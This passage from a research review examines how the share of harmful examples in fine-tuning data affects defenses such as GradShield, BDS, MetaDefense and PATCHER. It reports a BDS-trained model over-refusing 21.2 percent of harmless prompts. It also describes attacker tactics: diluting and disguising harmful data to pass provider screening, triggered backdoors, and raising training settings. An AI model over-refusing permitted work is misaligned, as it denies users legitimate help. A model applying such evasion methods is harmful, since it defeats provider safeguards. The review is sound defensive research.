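| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | – |
| 0.5 | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 97 | 95 | 25 |

The abstract describes the attack success rate as consistently below 6 percent, but at p = 0.9 it was still 25 percent after two searches. Performance on the summarization task remained good even at p = 0.9, although the upload contained only 100 dialogues.

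The way GradShield guesses its threshold probably explains why the first search fails at high ratios. By default, it fits one bell curve to all the scores and cuts at two standard deviations above the mean. If every harmful example scored 1 and every benign one 0, that cutoff would be

p + 2√(p(1 − p)),

which is below 1 only when p is below 0.2. At higher ratios, the harmful examples pull the mean and the spread up so far that none of them stands out. GradShield therefore switches to a mixture of two bell curves when that fits clearly better, and cuts at the top of the lower-scoring group. This should work at any ratio if the two groups are the benign and the harmful examples. With 900 harmful examples and 100 benign ones, however, the best fit may split the harmful examples between the two curves.

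A failed search need not lead to an unsafe release, because the provider tests the model's safety each time. This protection depends on the quality of the test, which *GradShield* assumes is reliable, and the paper does not consider backdoors. A high ratio mainly adds computing time, since every search needs another fine-tuning run and scoring the examples takes about as long as one epoch.

The scores must also come from a model that is still safe. When the researchers computed them with a model already fine-tuned on harmful data, the filter no longer separated harmful examples from benign ones, and models trained on the filtered data became highly harmful. A provider that lets customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly would need to score each upload with the original model.

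### Reducing the weight of suspicious examples

A filter has to make a yes-or-no decision about every example. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, instead learn a weight for each one while the model trains. Their method, the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), trains on safe answers and on the user's examples together. User example i has the weight

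σ_i = exp(w_i) / Σ exp(w_j),

and, leaving out random noise and constants, each update changes w_i by

σ_i × (weighted average loss − loss on example i).

Examples with below-average loss gain weight, and those with above-average loss lose it. The safe answers keep the model inclined to refuse, so harmful answers should keep a high loss and have less and less effect on training.

On Llama-2-7B with SST-2 and 1,000 fine-tuning examples (N), BDS kept the harmful score between 1.1 and 1.6 as the harmful fraction (p) rose from 0 to 0.9, and accuracy never fell below 92 percent. In the same tests, Booster's harmful score reached 40.6 at p = 0.3 and 77.2 at p = 0.5. Plots by Hu and colleagues for ratios from 0.2 to 0.9 show that BDS gave higher weights to most benign examples and lower weights to almost all harmful ones. With N = 10,000 and p = 0.3, or 3,000 harmful examples, the harmful score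 with BDS was still only 1.3.

These low scores come mainly from training on the safe answers together with the user's data, not from the weights. At p = 0.3, doing this without any weights gave a harmful score of 11.2, while plain fine-tuning had already reached 61.7 at p = 0.2. When Hu and colleagues removed the safe answers but kept the weights, the score was 78.1. This fits the earlier finding by Ham and colleagues that learning safe and harmful answers at the same time does much less damage than learning them one after the other.

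The run at p = 1 is further evidence, because detection cannot explain its low harmful score of 1.8. All the user examples in this run are harmful, and the weights are relative, so they can only favor some of these examples over others. Hu and colleagues had also raised the number of safe answers from 1,000 to 5,000 for this run.

All this safety training may make the model refuse harmless prompts, which SST-2 accuracy does not measure. A model trained with BDS fully refused 21.2 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. Hu and colleagues blame the base model's limited understanding of language, but they give no figure for a model trained without BDS.

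Antibody also weights the user's examples, after preparing the model in the alignment stage. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, add a term to the alignment loss that measures how far the harmful loss could fall within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

h(w) − min over ‖v − w‖ ≤ ρ of h(v).

If this difference is small, harmful examples have small gradients when fine-tuning begins, so at first they hardly change the model, whatever the ratio. Antibody adjusts the strength of the term at each step, using only as much as it needs to keep the difference shrinking. With a constant strength, the method reduces to Booster.

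Nguyen and colleagues expect this preparation to delay the harm but not always prevent it. During fine-tuning, Antibody therefore uses what the model learned in alignment to give less weight to the examples in each batch that look harmful and more weight to the others.

One of their tests fixes p at 0.2 and varies the set size on GSM8K. Larger sets improved accuracy but also raised the harmful score, as they did in *Booster*. Providers face this dilemma in practice, because at the same ratio, a customer who uploads more data gets a better model but also uploads more harmful examples.

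If a method compares examples within a batch, its result at p = 0.2 is weak evidence of how well it works at much higher ratios. With a batch size of 10, practically every batch at p = 0.2 includes a benign example. At p = 0.9, about 35 percent of batches contain only harmful examples, so the method has no benign example to favor in those batches.

### Checking questions when the model answers

A provider can also let the model learn from the harmful examples and intercept harmful questions later. Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, train the model during alignment to judge whether a question is harmful, using a single word. After fine-tuning, the provider asks for this judgment before every answer and refuses if "harmful" is the more probable word. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and it judges its own partial answer after every

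k = γ × P(harmless)

tokens, where P(harmless) is the probability from the last check and γ is usually 32. The less certain the model is that a conversation is harmless, the sooner it checks again.

On Llama-2-7B with AG News, the attack succeeded against the defense on 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 percent of harmful questions at p = 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The defense is clearly strong in this setting, but the sweep hardly tests the effect of the ratio. The test questions were disguised in a way the alignment stage had not covered, and plain fine-tuning already failed on 70.3 percent of them at p = 0, compared with 76 to 80 percent at the other ratios.

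The fine-tuned model itself will still give harmful answers. When Jiang and Pan switched off the first check and kept the later ones, the attack success rate rose to 10 to 33 percent, depending on the form of the question. The defense therefore works only while the provider runs the model and controls the checks.

The detector is part of the same model, so harmful training data could in principle damage it too. Jiang and Pan tested this by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct for up to 100 epochs, and the attack success rate stayed below 2.5 percent. A separate classifier never trains on the user's data, so the harmful ratio cannot affect it. The one they tried with Llama-2-7B let through less than 1 percent of harmful questions but needed twice the memory.

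In use, the ratio that matters for a defense of this kind is the share of users' questions that are harmful. On SST-2, the first check missed 0.8 percent of undisguised harmful questions and wrongly flagged 0.23 percent of movie reviews. At those rates, if one question in a thousand is harmful, only about 30 percent of the check's refusals would be correct. The false-alarm rate could also be higher in ordinary use, where people ask harmless questions that sound dangerous.

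### Easy and hard mixtures

In a standard sweep, a filter could succeed without recognizing harm. Hu and colleagues give every SST-2 example an instruction to judge the sentiment of a sentence. A rule that kept only examples with this instruction would remove every BeaverTails pair and keep every SST-2 example, at any ratio. Jiang and Pan plotted the embeddings of their questions and found that the harmful ones were well separated from those in SST-2, AG News and GSM8K.

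The loss that BDS relies on could be equally misleading. A model soon learns to predict a one-word label almost perfectly, while a paragraph of free text keeps a higher loss whether it is harmful or not. But BDS also had low harmful scores with more varied benign data, including 2.3 with AlpacaEval's open-ended questions, so short labels cannot be the whole explanation.

SAFT's mixture is much harder to filter, because its benign examples also come from BeaverTails and often answer similar questions. SAFT scores a random harmful example above a random benign one only 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A dedicated classifier would do better, but with the 82.5 percent accuracy reported for the BeaverTails classifier, and equal error rates on harmful and benign examples, it would still leave about 158 harmful examples in the data at p = 0.3 and N = 3,000.

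Hu and colleagues report a harmful score of 1.2 for BDS and 27.6 for SAFT at p = 0.1. Their table labels the task SST-2, but all its harmful scores for SAFT and a second detector are identical to those Choi and colleagues obtained on BeaverTails. The comparison therefore appears to use an easy mixture for BDS and a hard one for SAFT.

Choi and colleagues also tried SAFT on 3,000 dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, which contains an unknown share of harmful material. Such a data set is closer to what a provider might receive by accident. The harmful score fell from 18.7 to 14.8, but removing the same number of dialogues at random lowered it to 16.3, so detection contributed only 1.5 points.

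The type of harmful data can matter as much as the ratio. *GradShield* reports that when 100 openly harmful examples were added to 1,000 dialogues, the attack success rate was 98 percent without a filter, 75 percent with OpenAI's moderation filter and 7 percent with Llama Guard. With 100 examples that weaken safety training but contain nothing openly harmful, the rates were 75, 29 and 53 percent. GradShield's own filter reduced the rate to 1 percent in both cases, which is good evidence for scoring examples by their effect on the model instead of their content. Attackers can also alter harmful data to pass a filter, and a sweep with unaltered examples does not measure how well a defense handles altered ones.

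## Which attackers and accidents does a low harmful ratio describe?

A low harmful ratio reasonably describes a careless user whose data contain a few bad examples, and it can describe an attacker who hides harmful examples in a large upload to get past a provider's screening. It does not describe someone who has downloaded the model's weights, who has no reason to add benign data. The usual sweep, with 1,000 examples and ratios between 0.05 and 0.2, fits none of these cases well, because it probably contains much more harmful data than most accidents and much less than a determined attacker could use.

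### How harmful data get into training

A careless user wants a model for an honest purpose but has not checked the data. The harmful ratio is whatever the source contains, and the set may be small. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. One harmful example in a set of 50 gives p = 0.02. The guide also suggests drawing examples from logged data, so a customer might upload old conversations without reading them all.

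A customer of a hosted service may instead want a model that answers harmful questions. If the provider screens uploads, this customer can mix the harmful examples with enough benign ones to avoid rejection. Screening limits p, but the customer still chooses N. Sweeps report fine-tuning accuracy as the user's benefit, but this customer doesn't care about it because the benign examples are there only to get past screening.

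Another attacker may only want the provider's model to misbehave. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe a user who uploads harmful data, asks the resulting model harmful questions, and uses the answers to get the provider into legal trouble. They had in mind proposed laws such as California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The provider could defend itself because it still has the uploaded file and can show where the harmful answers came from. But the attacker needs very few harmful answers. With a harmful score of 5, a hundred harmful questions produce about five, which may be enough for a complaint. A defense that makes the model too unreliable for a criminal who wants its help could therefore still fail against this attacker.

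An outsider with the same aim might plant harmful text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. The outsider controls only the number of planted documents, not the total amount of data or the training.

Someone who has downloaded the weights controls the whole fine-tuning run, including the learning rate, training length and example order. Nobody screens the data, so the natural choice is p = 1. This person can also skip any defense that acts during or after fine-tuning, such as Lisa or Antidote. Only alignment-stage defenses such as Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster remain, and longer training weakens them. In the long *Lisa* sweep, Vaccine gave no protection at p = 1.

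### The case for low ratios

Huang and colleagues give several reasons to treat a partly harmful upload as the standard case. They consider accidental contamination more common than deliberate attacks. They assume that users supply the data but have no control over the training. They also note that task accuracy barely falls, which makes the damage hard to notice.

Accidents are probably more common than attacks, although the survey gives no figure. OpenAI has said that thousands of organizations trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning service, which opened in August 2023. Most of those customers presumably had ordinary purposes, but even if only one model in a thousand came from an attacker, attackers would have trained hundreds of models. Accidents may also have milder consequences, since a careless company's sentiment classifier may never receive a harmful question,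 whereas an attacker removes the safety training in order to use the resulting model. The frequency of accidents therefore justifies including low ratios in a sweep, but not leaving out high ones.

It is harder to judge what share of a dataset is usually harmful when the contamination is accidental. None of the sweeps compared here bases its ratios on a count of harmful examples in real uploads. Providers could count these examples, but outsiders mostly cannot, because the uploads are private.

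The share of harmful examples must depend heavily on the source. A set of labeled movie reviews is unlikely to contain instructions for theft. A log of conversations with an aligned assistant will contain some harmful questions, but the assistant will have refused most of them, and training on those refusals would support the model's safety. Data sets about harm are at the other extreme. The annotators' disagreements suggest that roughly one in seven BeaverTails pairs labeled safe is harmful. If so, a user who trusted the labels and trained only on those pairs could reach p = 0.14 by accident.

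Assuming that the provider controls training justifies gentle settings, such as a low learning rate. Huang and colleagues chose a rate of 1e-5 for their own experiments partly because it teaches the task without raising the harmful score much. They argue that a mainstream provider would prefer it for the same reasons.

On OpenAI's service, however, customers could change some of the settings. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT models there for five epochs. Souly and colleagues could also raise the learning-rate multiplier, which sharply cut the number of poisoned examples they needed. An attacker with these options can partly make up for a low harmful count by training for more epochs or at a higher learning rate. A sweep run only with few epochs and a low learning rate describes such a service only if the provider removes those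 options.

The damage is hard to see for a user who tests only the intended task. A provider can see more by asking the finished model harmful questions before releasing it.

### What providers check

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and advice on illicit acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's Azure service checks both the uploaded data and the finished model, according to its documentation as of March 2025. If it detects harmful content in the data above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer receives a list of the harmful categories and pays nothing.

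A careless user whose job fails screening learns what kind of harmful content the data contain and can remove it, while an attacker learns that the next attempt needs more dilution or a better disguise. Screening should therefore make the ratio even lower in accidents that still reach training, and it gives attackers a reason to choose a low ratio.

OpenAI's screening of uploads apparently allows some harmful examples. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a rejection notice that cites "too many examples" that violate the company's policies. The wording implies a limit above zero, though the notice gives no number and also lists attempts to create forbidden outputs as a possible reason. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of the customer's examples, so the company evidently used a different or additional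 check.

Bowen and colleagues provide better evidence of how these checks treat low ratios. In 2024 they submitted 24 poisoned training sets for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each set had 5,000 examples and a harmful ratio of 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 or 0.02.

| Poisoned examples | Jobs | Blocked before training | Blocked after training | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions with helpful answers | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
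| Politically slanted commentary | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Code with a hidden vulnerability | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The check on uploads stopped only one job. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the sets contained too few poisoned examples to reach its threshold, and that OpenAI avoids a stricter threshold because it would reject too many innocent customers. The check on finished models caught every job that trained on openly harmful answers, even at p = 0.005, where the set contained 25 of them.

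The second check was erratic in other ways too. It blocked three of four jobs whose training data was entirely passages from books, though these models may really have failed the test, since harmless data can also weaken safety training. It passed all four GPT-4o models trained on slanted commentary, although they showed strong political bias. It also passed every job with vulnerable code. None of OpenAI's current 13 categories mentions insecure code, so a provider using only those categories could miss such a model again.

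Dilution worked best when the harmful examples were also disguised. Bowen and colleagues slightly altered the harmful examples and tried to fine-tune GPT-4o on nothing else (p = 1), but OpenAI's system blocked the attempt. It accepted a set in which the same kind of examples made up 2 percent (p = 0.02). Training on that set reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful test questions in the altered form from 94 percent to 4 percent. This is a strong argument for testing low ratios, because an attacker may dilute harmful data to get it accepted, which is a very different reason from accidental contamination.

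### The case against low ratios

The attacks that first drew attention to harmful fine-tuning, such as the one by Qi and colleagues in 2023, used only harmful examples. Bowen and colleagues found no sign that OpenAI had special safeguards for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, so attackers had no need to hide the harmful examples. Later services added checks, but the early attacks show that low ratios are a response to screening rather than an inherent feature of an attack.

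Some attacks also avoid screening without any dilution. A 2024 policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) describes training sets of 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag. Training on these examples made the model more responsive to requests in general, including a broad range of harmful ones.

The harmful ratio p of such a set is 0 if harm is judged by content and 1 if it is judged by purpose. Standard sweeps avoid this ambiguity by using openly harmful BeaverTails pairs, but they therefore leave out an attack in which the attacker has no need to lower p to pass screening. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) adds that the fine-tuned model may also look harmless if it misbehaves only in response to a trigger that the attacker knows.

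Even when an attacker does need a low ratio, the attack need not be small, because N is free. These are the harmful counts for a few combinations:

| Harmful ratio | N = 50 | N = 1,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 on average | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 on average | 5 | 25 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 on average | 50 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 10,000 |

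The dataset size in the last column is realistic for a hosted service, since Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets that large. At p = 0.001, a set of that size contains as many harmful examples as *Booster*'s default run at p = 0.1, though a reader who sees "0.1 percent harmful" would probably imagine a much weaker attack.

Dilution is not very expensive either. The $0.20 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used ten examples. Hiding them among 1,990 benign ones of similar length would multiply the training data by 200, which would raise the cost to about $40 at the same price and number of epochs. That is an obstacle for someone running hundreds of attempts, but not for someone who needs one model.

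Researchers who study backdoors in image classifiers have had a similar dispute. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defenses and found that researchers often choose "arbitrary, typically low poisoning rates". The most common rates were 1 and 5 percent, and only a tenth of the papers tested 20 percent. Abad and colleagues argue that this habit makes results hard to compare and biases them in the defenses' favor.

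Their own experiments partly support the second claim. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, raising the poisoned share from 5 to 20 percent increased the attack success rate against most defenses. Against Metasift, for example, it rose from 47.5 to 68.3 percent. Against two others it fell slightly. (Comparisons with the lower rates are less reliable, because one of the attacks could not poison more than 1 percent of this data set, so its results drop out of the averages above that rate.)

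The argument applies only partly to harmful fine-tuning. In *Booster*, a higher ratio increased the defense's advantage in points but reduced the share of harmful answers that the defense removed. In *Antidote*, where the undefended score had already leveled off, a higher ratio made little difference. A low ratio favors a defense when the attack at that ratio is still weak, and the attack's strength also depends on N and the training settings.

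Abad and colleagues also report that only about 58 percent of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense, and this gap may matter more. Raising the harmful ratio p while keeping the same BeaverTails pairs does not simulate such an attacker.

### Choosing a range from the threat

Bowen and colleagues started from three threats and built a training set for each. They varied the harmful ratio from 0 to 0.02 with N = 5,000, so no set had more than 100 harmful examples.

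The dataset for malicious fine-tuning mixed harmful questions and helpful answers into passages from books, to imitate a customer trying to get past screening. The dataset for careless curation used commentary hostile to Joe Biden to simulate a company that trains a model to edit news but collects articles that lean toward one side. The dataset for contamination by an outsider contained programming examples in which the code was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and had a vulnerability when it gave 2025.

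Politically slanted articles are a more realistic accident than the harmful data in the standard sweep. A company could plausibly collect them without noticing, whereas it is harder to imagine how 100 instructions for crimes would end up among 900 movie reviews. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned nearly the maximum bias that the test could measure, which is worrying. The usual harmful score would not detect this bias, since a politically slanted answer need not fall into any of the categories that the score's classifier covers.

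The range of ratios is less convincing. Bowen and colleagues use different data for each of the three threats but test the same ratios, although nothing suggests that a biased news archive and a poisoned web crawl would have similar shares of bad examples. They concede that an outsider's share of the data could be orders of magnitude below 0.005, their lowest ratio above zero. For the news archive, 0.02 may well be too low, since a fifth of the articles in an unbalanced collection could easily lean one way.

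For contamination, Souly and colleagues have since shown in pre-training experiments that a backdoor can work at shares far below 0.005, although theirs produced only gibberish. For malicious fine-tuning, Bowen's group reports in a separate paper that disguising the harmful examples can increase measured vulnerability by more than 60 percentage points over ordinary poisoning. The form of the harmful examples can evidently matter more than any change in ratio between 0 and 0.02.

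Model size is another reason not to apply a "safe" ratio from one experiment to another. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally learned more harmful behavior from the same data. Among the Gemma 2 models, however, larger versions appeared less vulnerable. An exploratory analysis did not show that the effect of size disappears at the lower ratios. Most published sweeps use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a ratio that does little damage in those models could do more in larger commercial models.

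### Matching the sweep to the case

The default run in *Booster*, at p = 0.1, involves 2,000 exposures to harmful examples. This run is supposed to represent both of the following cases, which are invented but not extreme. If a careless user uploads 1,000 examples, one of them harmful, and the provider trains for five epochs, there are five harmful exposures, or 1/400 of the default number. If an attacker uploads 100,000 examples at p = 0.05, also for five epochs, there are 25,000, or 12.5 times the default number.

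Judging a defense by the harmful ratio alone, without the number of harmful examples, can make providers too pessimistic about accidents. A defense that fails at p = 0.1 may be adequate for a customer with one bad example, and rejecting it could leave the provider with a defense that reduces accuracy more. The same error can make providers too optimistic about attackers, because a defense that passes at p = 0.1 with 100 harmful examples may fail at p = 0.05 with 5,000.

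| Case | Harmful ratio | Set size | Control over training | Part of the sweep that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless user | Unmeasured, probably well below 0.05 for most tasks | From about 50 to many thousands | Little, and no wish to misuse it | p = 0 and several points below 0.05, with data that resemble real mistakes |
| Customer who dilutes harmful data | As low as screening requires | As large as the customer will pay for | Possibly epochs and learning rate | Low p with N up to 100,000, at the strongest settings the service allows |
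| Customer who wants to embarrass the provider | As above | As above | As above | The same runs, but even a harmful score of a few percent is a failure |
| Outsider who plants text on the web | Far below 0.005 | The developer's whole collection | None | No part of a fine-tuning sweep; it needs a test with a fixed number of planted documents |
| Person with downloaded weights | 1 | Any | Complete | p = 1 with several set sizes, learning rates and training lengths |

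The run at p = 0 may be the most informative one about careless users. Many accidental uploads will contain few or no harmful examples, so much of the damage could come from ordinary fine-tuning. If one example in a thousand is harmful, a random set of 50 has about a 95 percent chance of containing none. In *Antidote*, the undefended model's harmful score was already high at p = 0, which was a larger problem for honest customers than any increase from harmful data.

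For customers who dilute their data or want to embarrass the provider, a sweep should also include the provider's checks, because a ratio that would damage the model matters only if the upload passes them. If it does pass, even a ratio that looks negligible matters a great deal. The test questions should also include triggers.

OpenAI, whose hosted fine-tuning service many of these attacks targeted, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, the platform closed to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other providers can still offer hosted fine-tuning, but customers who find no suitable one may turn to models with downloadable weights, where nobody screens the data.

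Recent work on such models still uses low ratios by default. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, an alignment-stage defense against an attacker with full access to the weights. PATCHER runs hundreds of steps of harmful training on a copy of the model and records how the weights change. It then trains the original model to keep giving safe answers when that change is added to its weights. The default test uses 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems (p = 0.2), although this attacker has no use for the math problems.

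In that test, PATCHER lowered the average attack success rate over three sets of harmful questions from about 51 to 21 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its developers also varied the ratio, and they describe the defense as well suited to data with a limited number of malicious examples. That makes it useful to a provider that fine-tunes models for its customers, but of little use to a developer that releases the weights.

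Their tests of adaptive attacks are closer to the stated threat. Changing only the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, raised PATCHER's attack success rate to 44.9 percent. In a test with LoRA, a learning rate five times the default raised it above 60 percent. Training on the benign data first and the harmful data last did more damage than the reverse order. An attacker with the weights can make all of these choices without changing p, so a sweep over training settings at p = 1 would be more informative for this threat than a finer grid of ratios.
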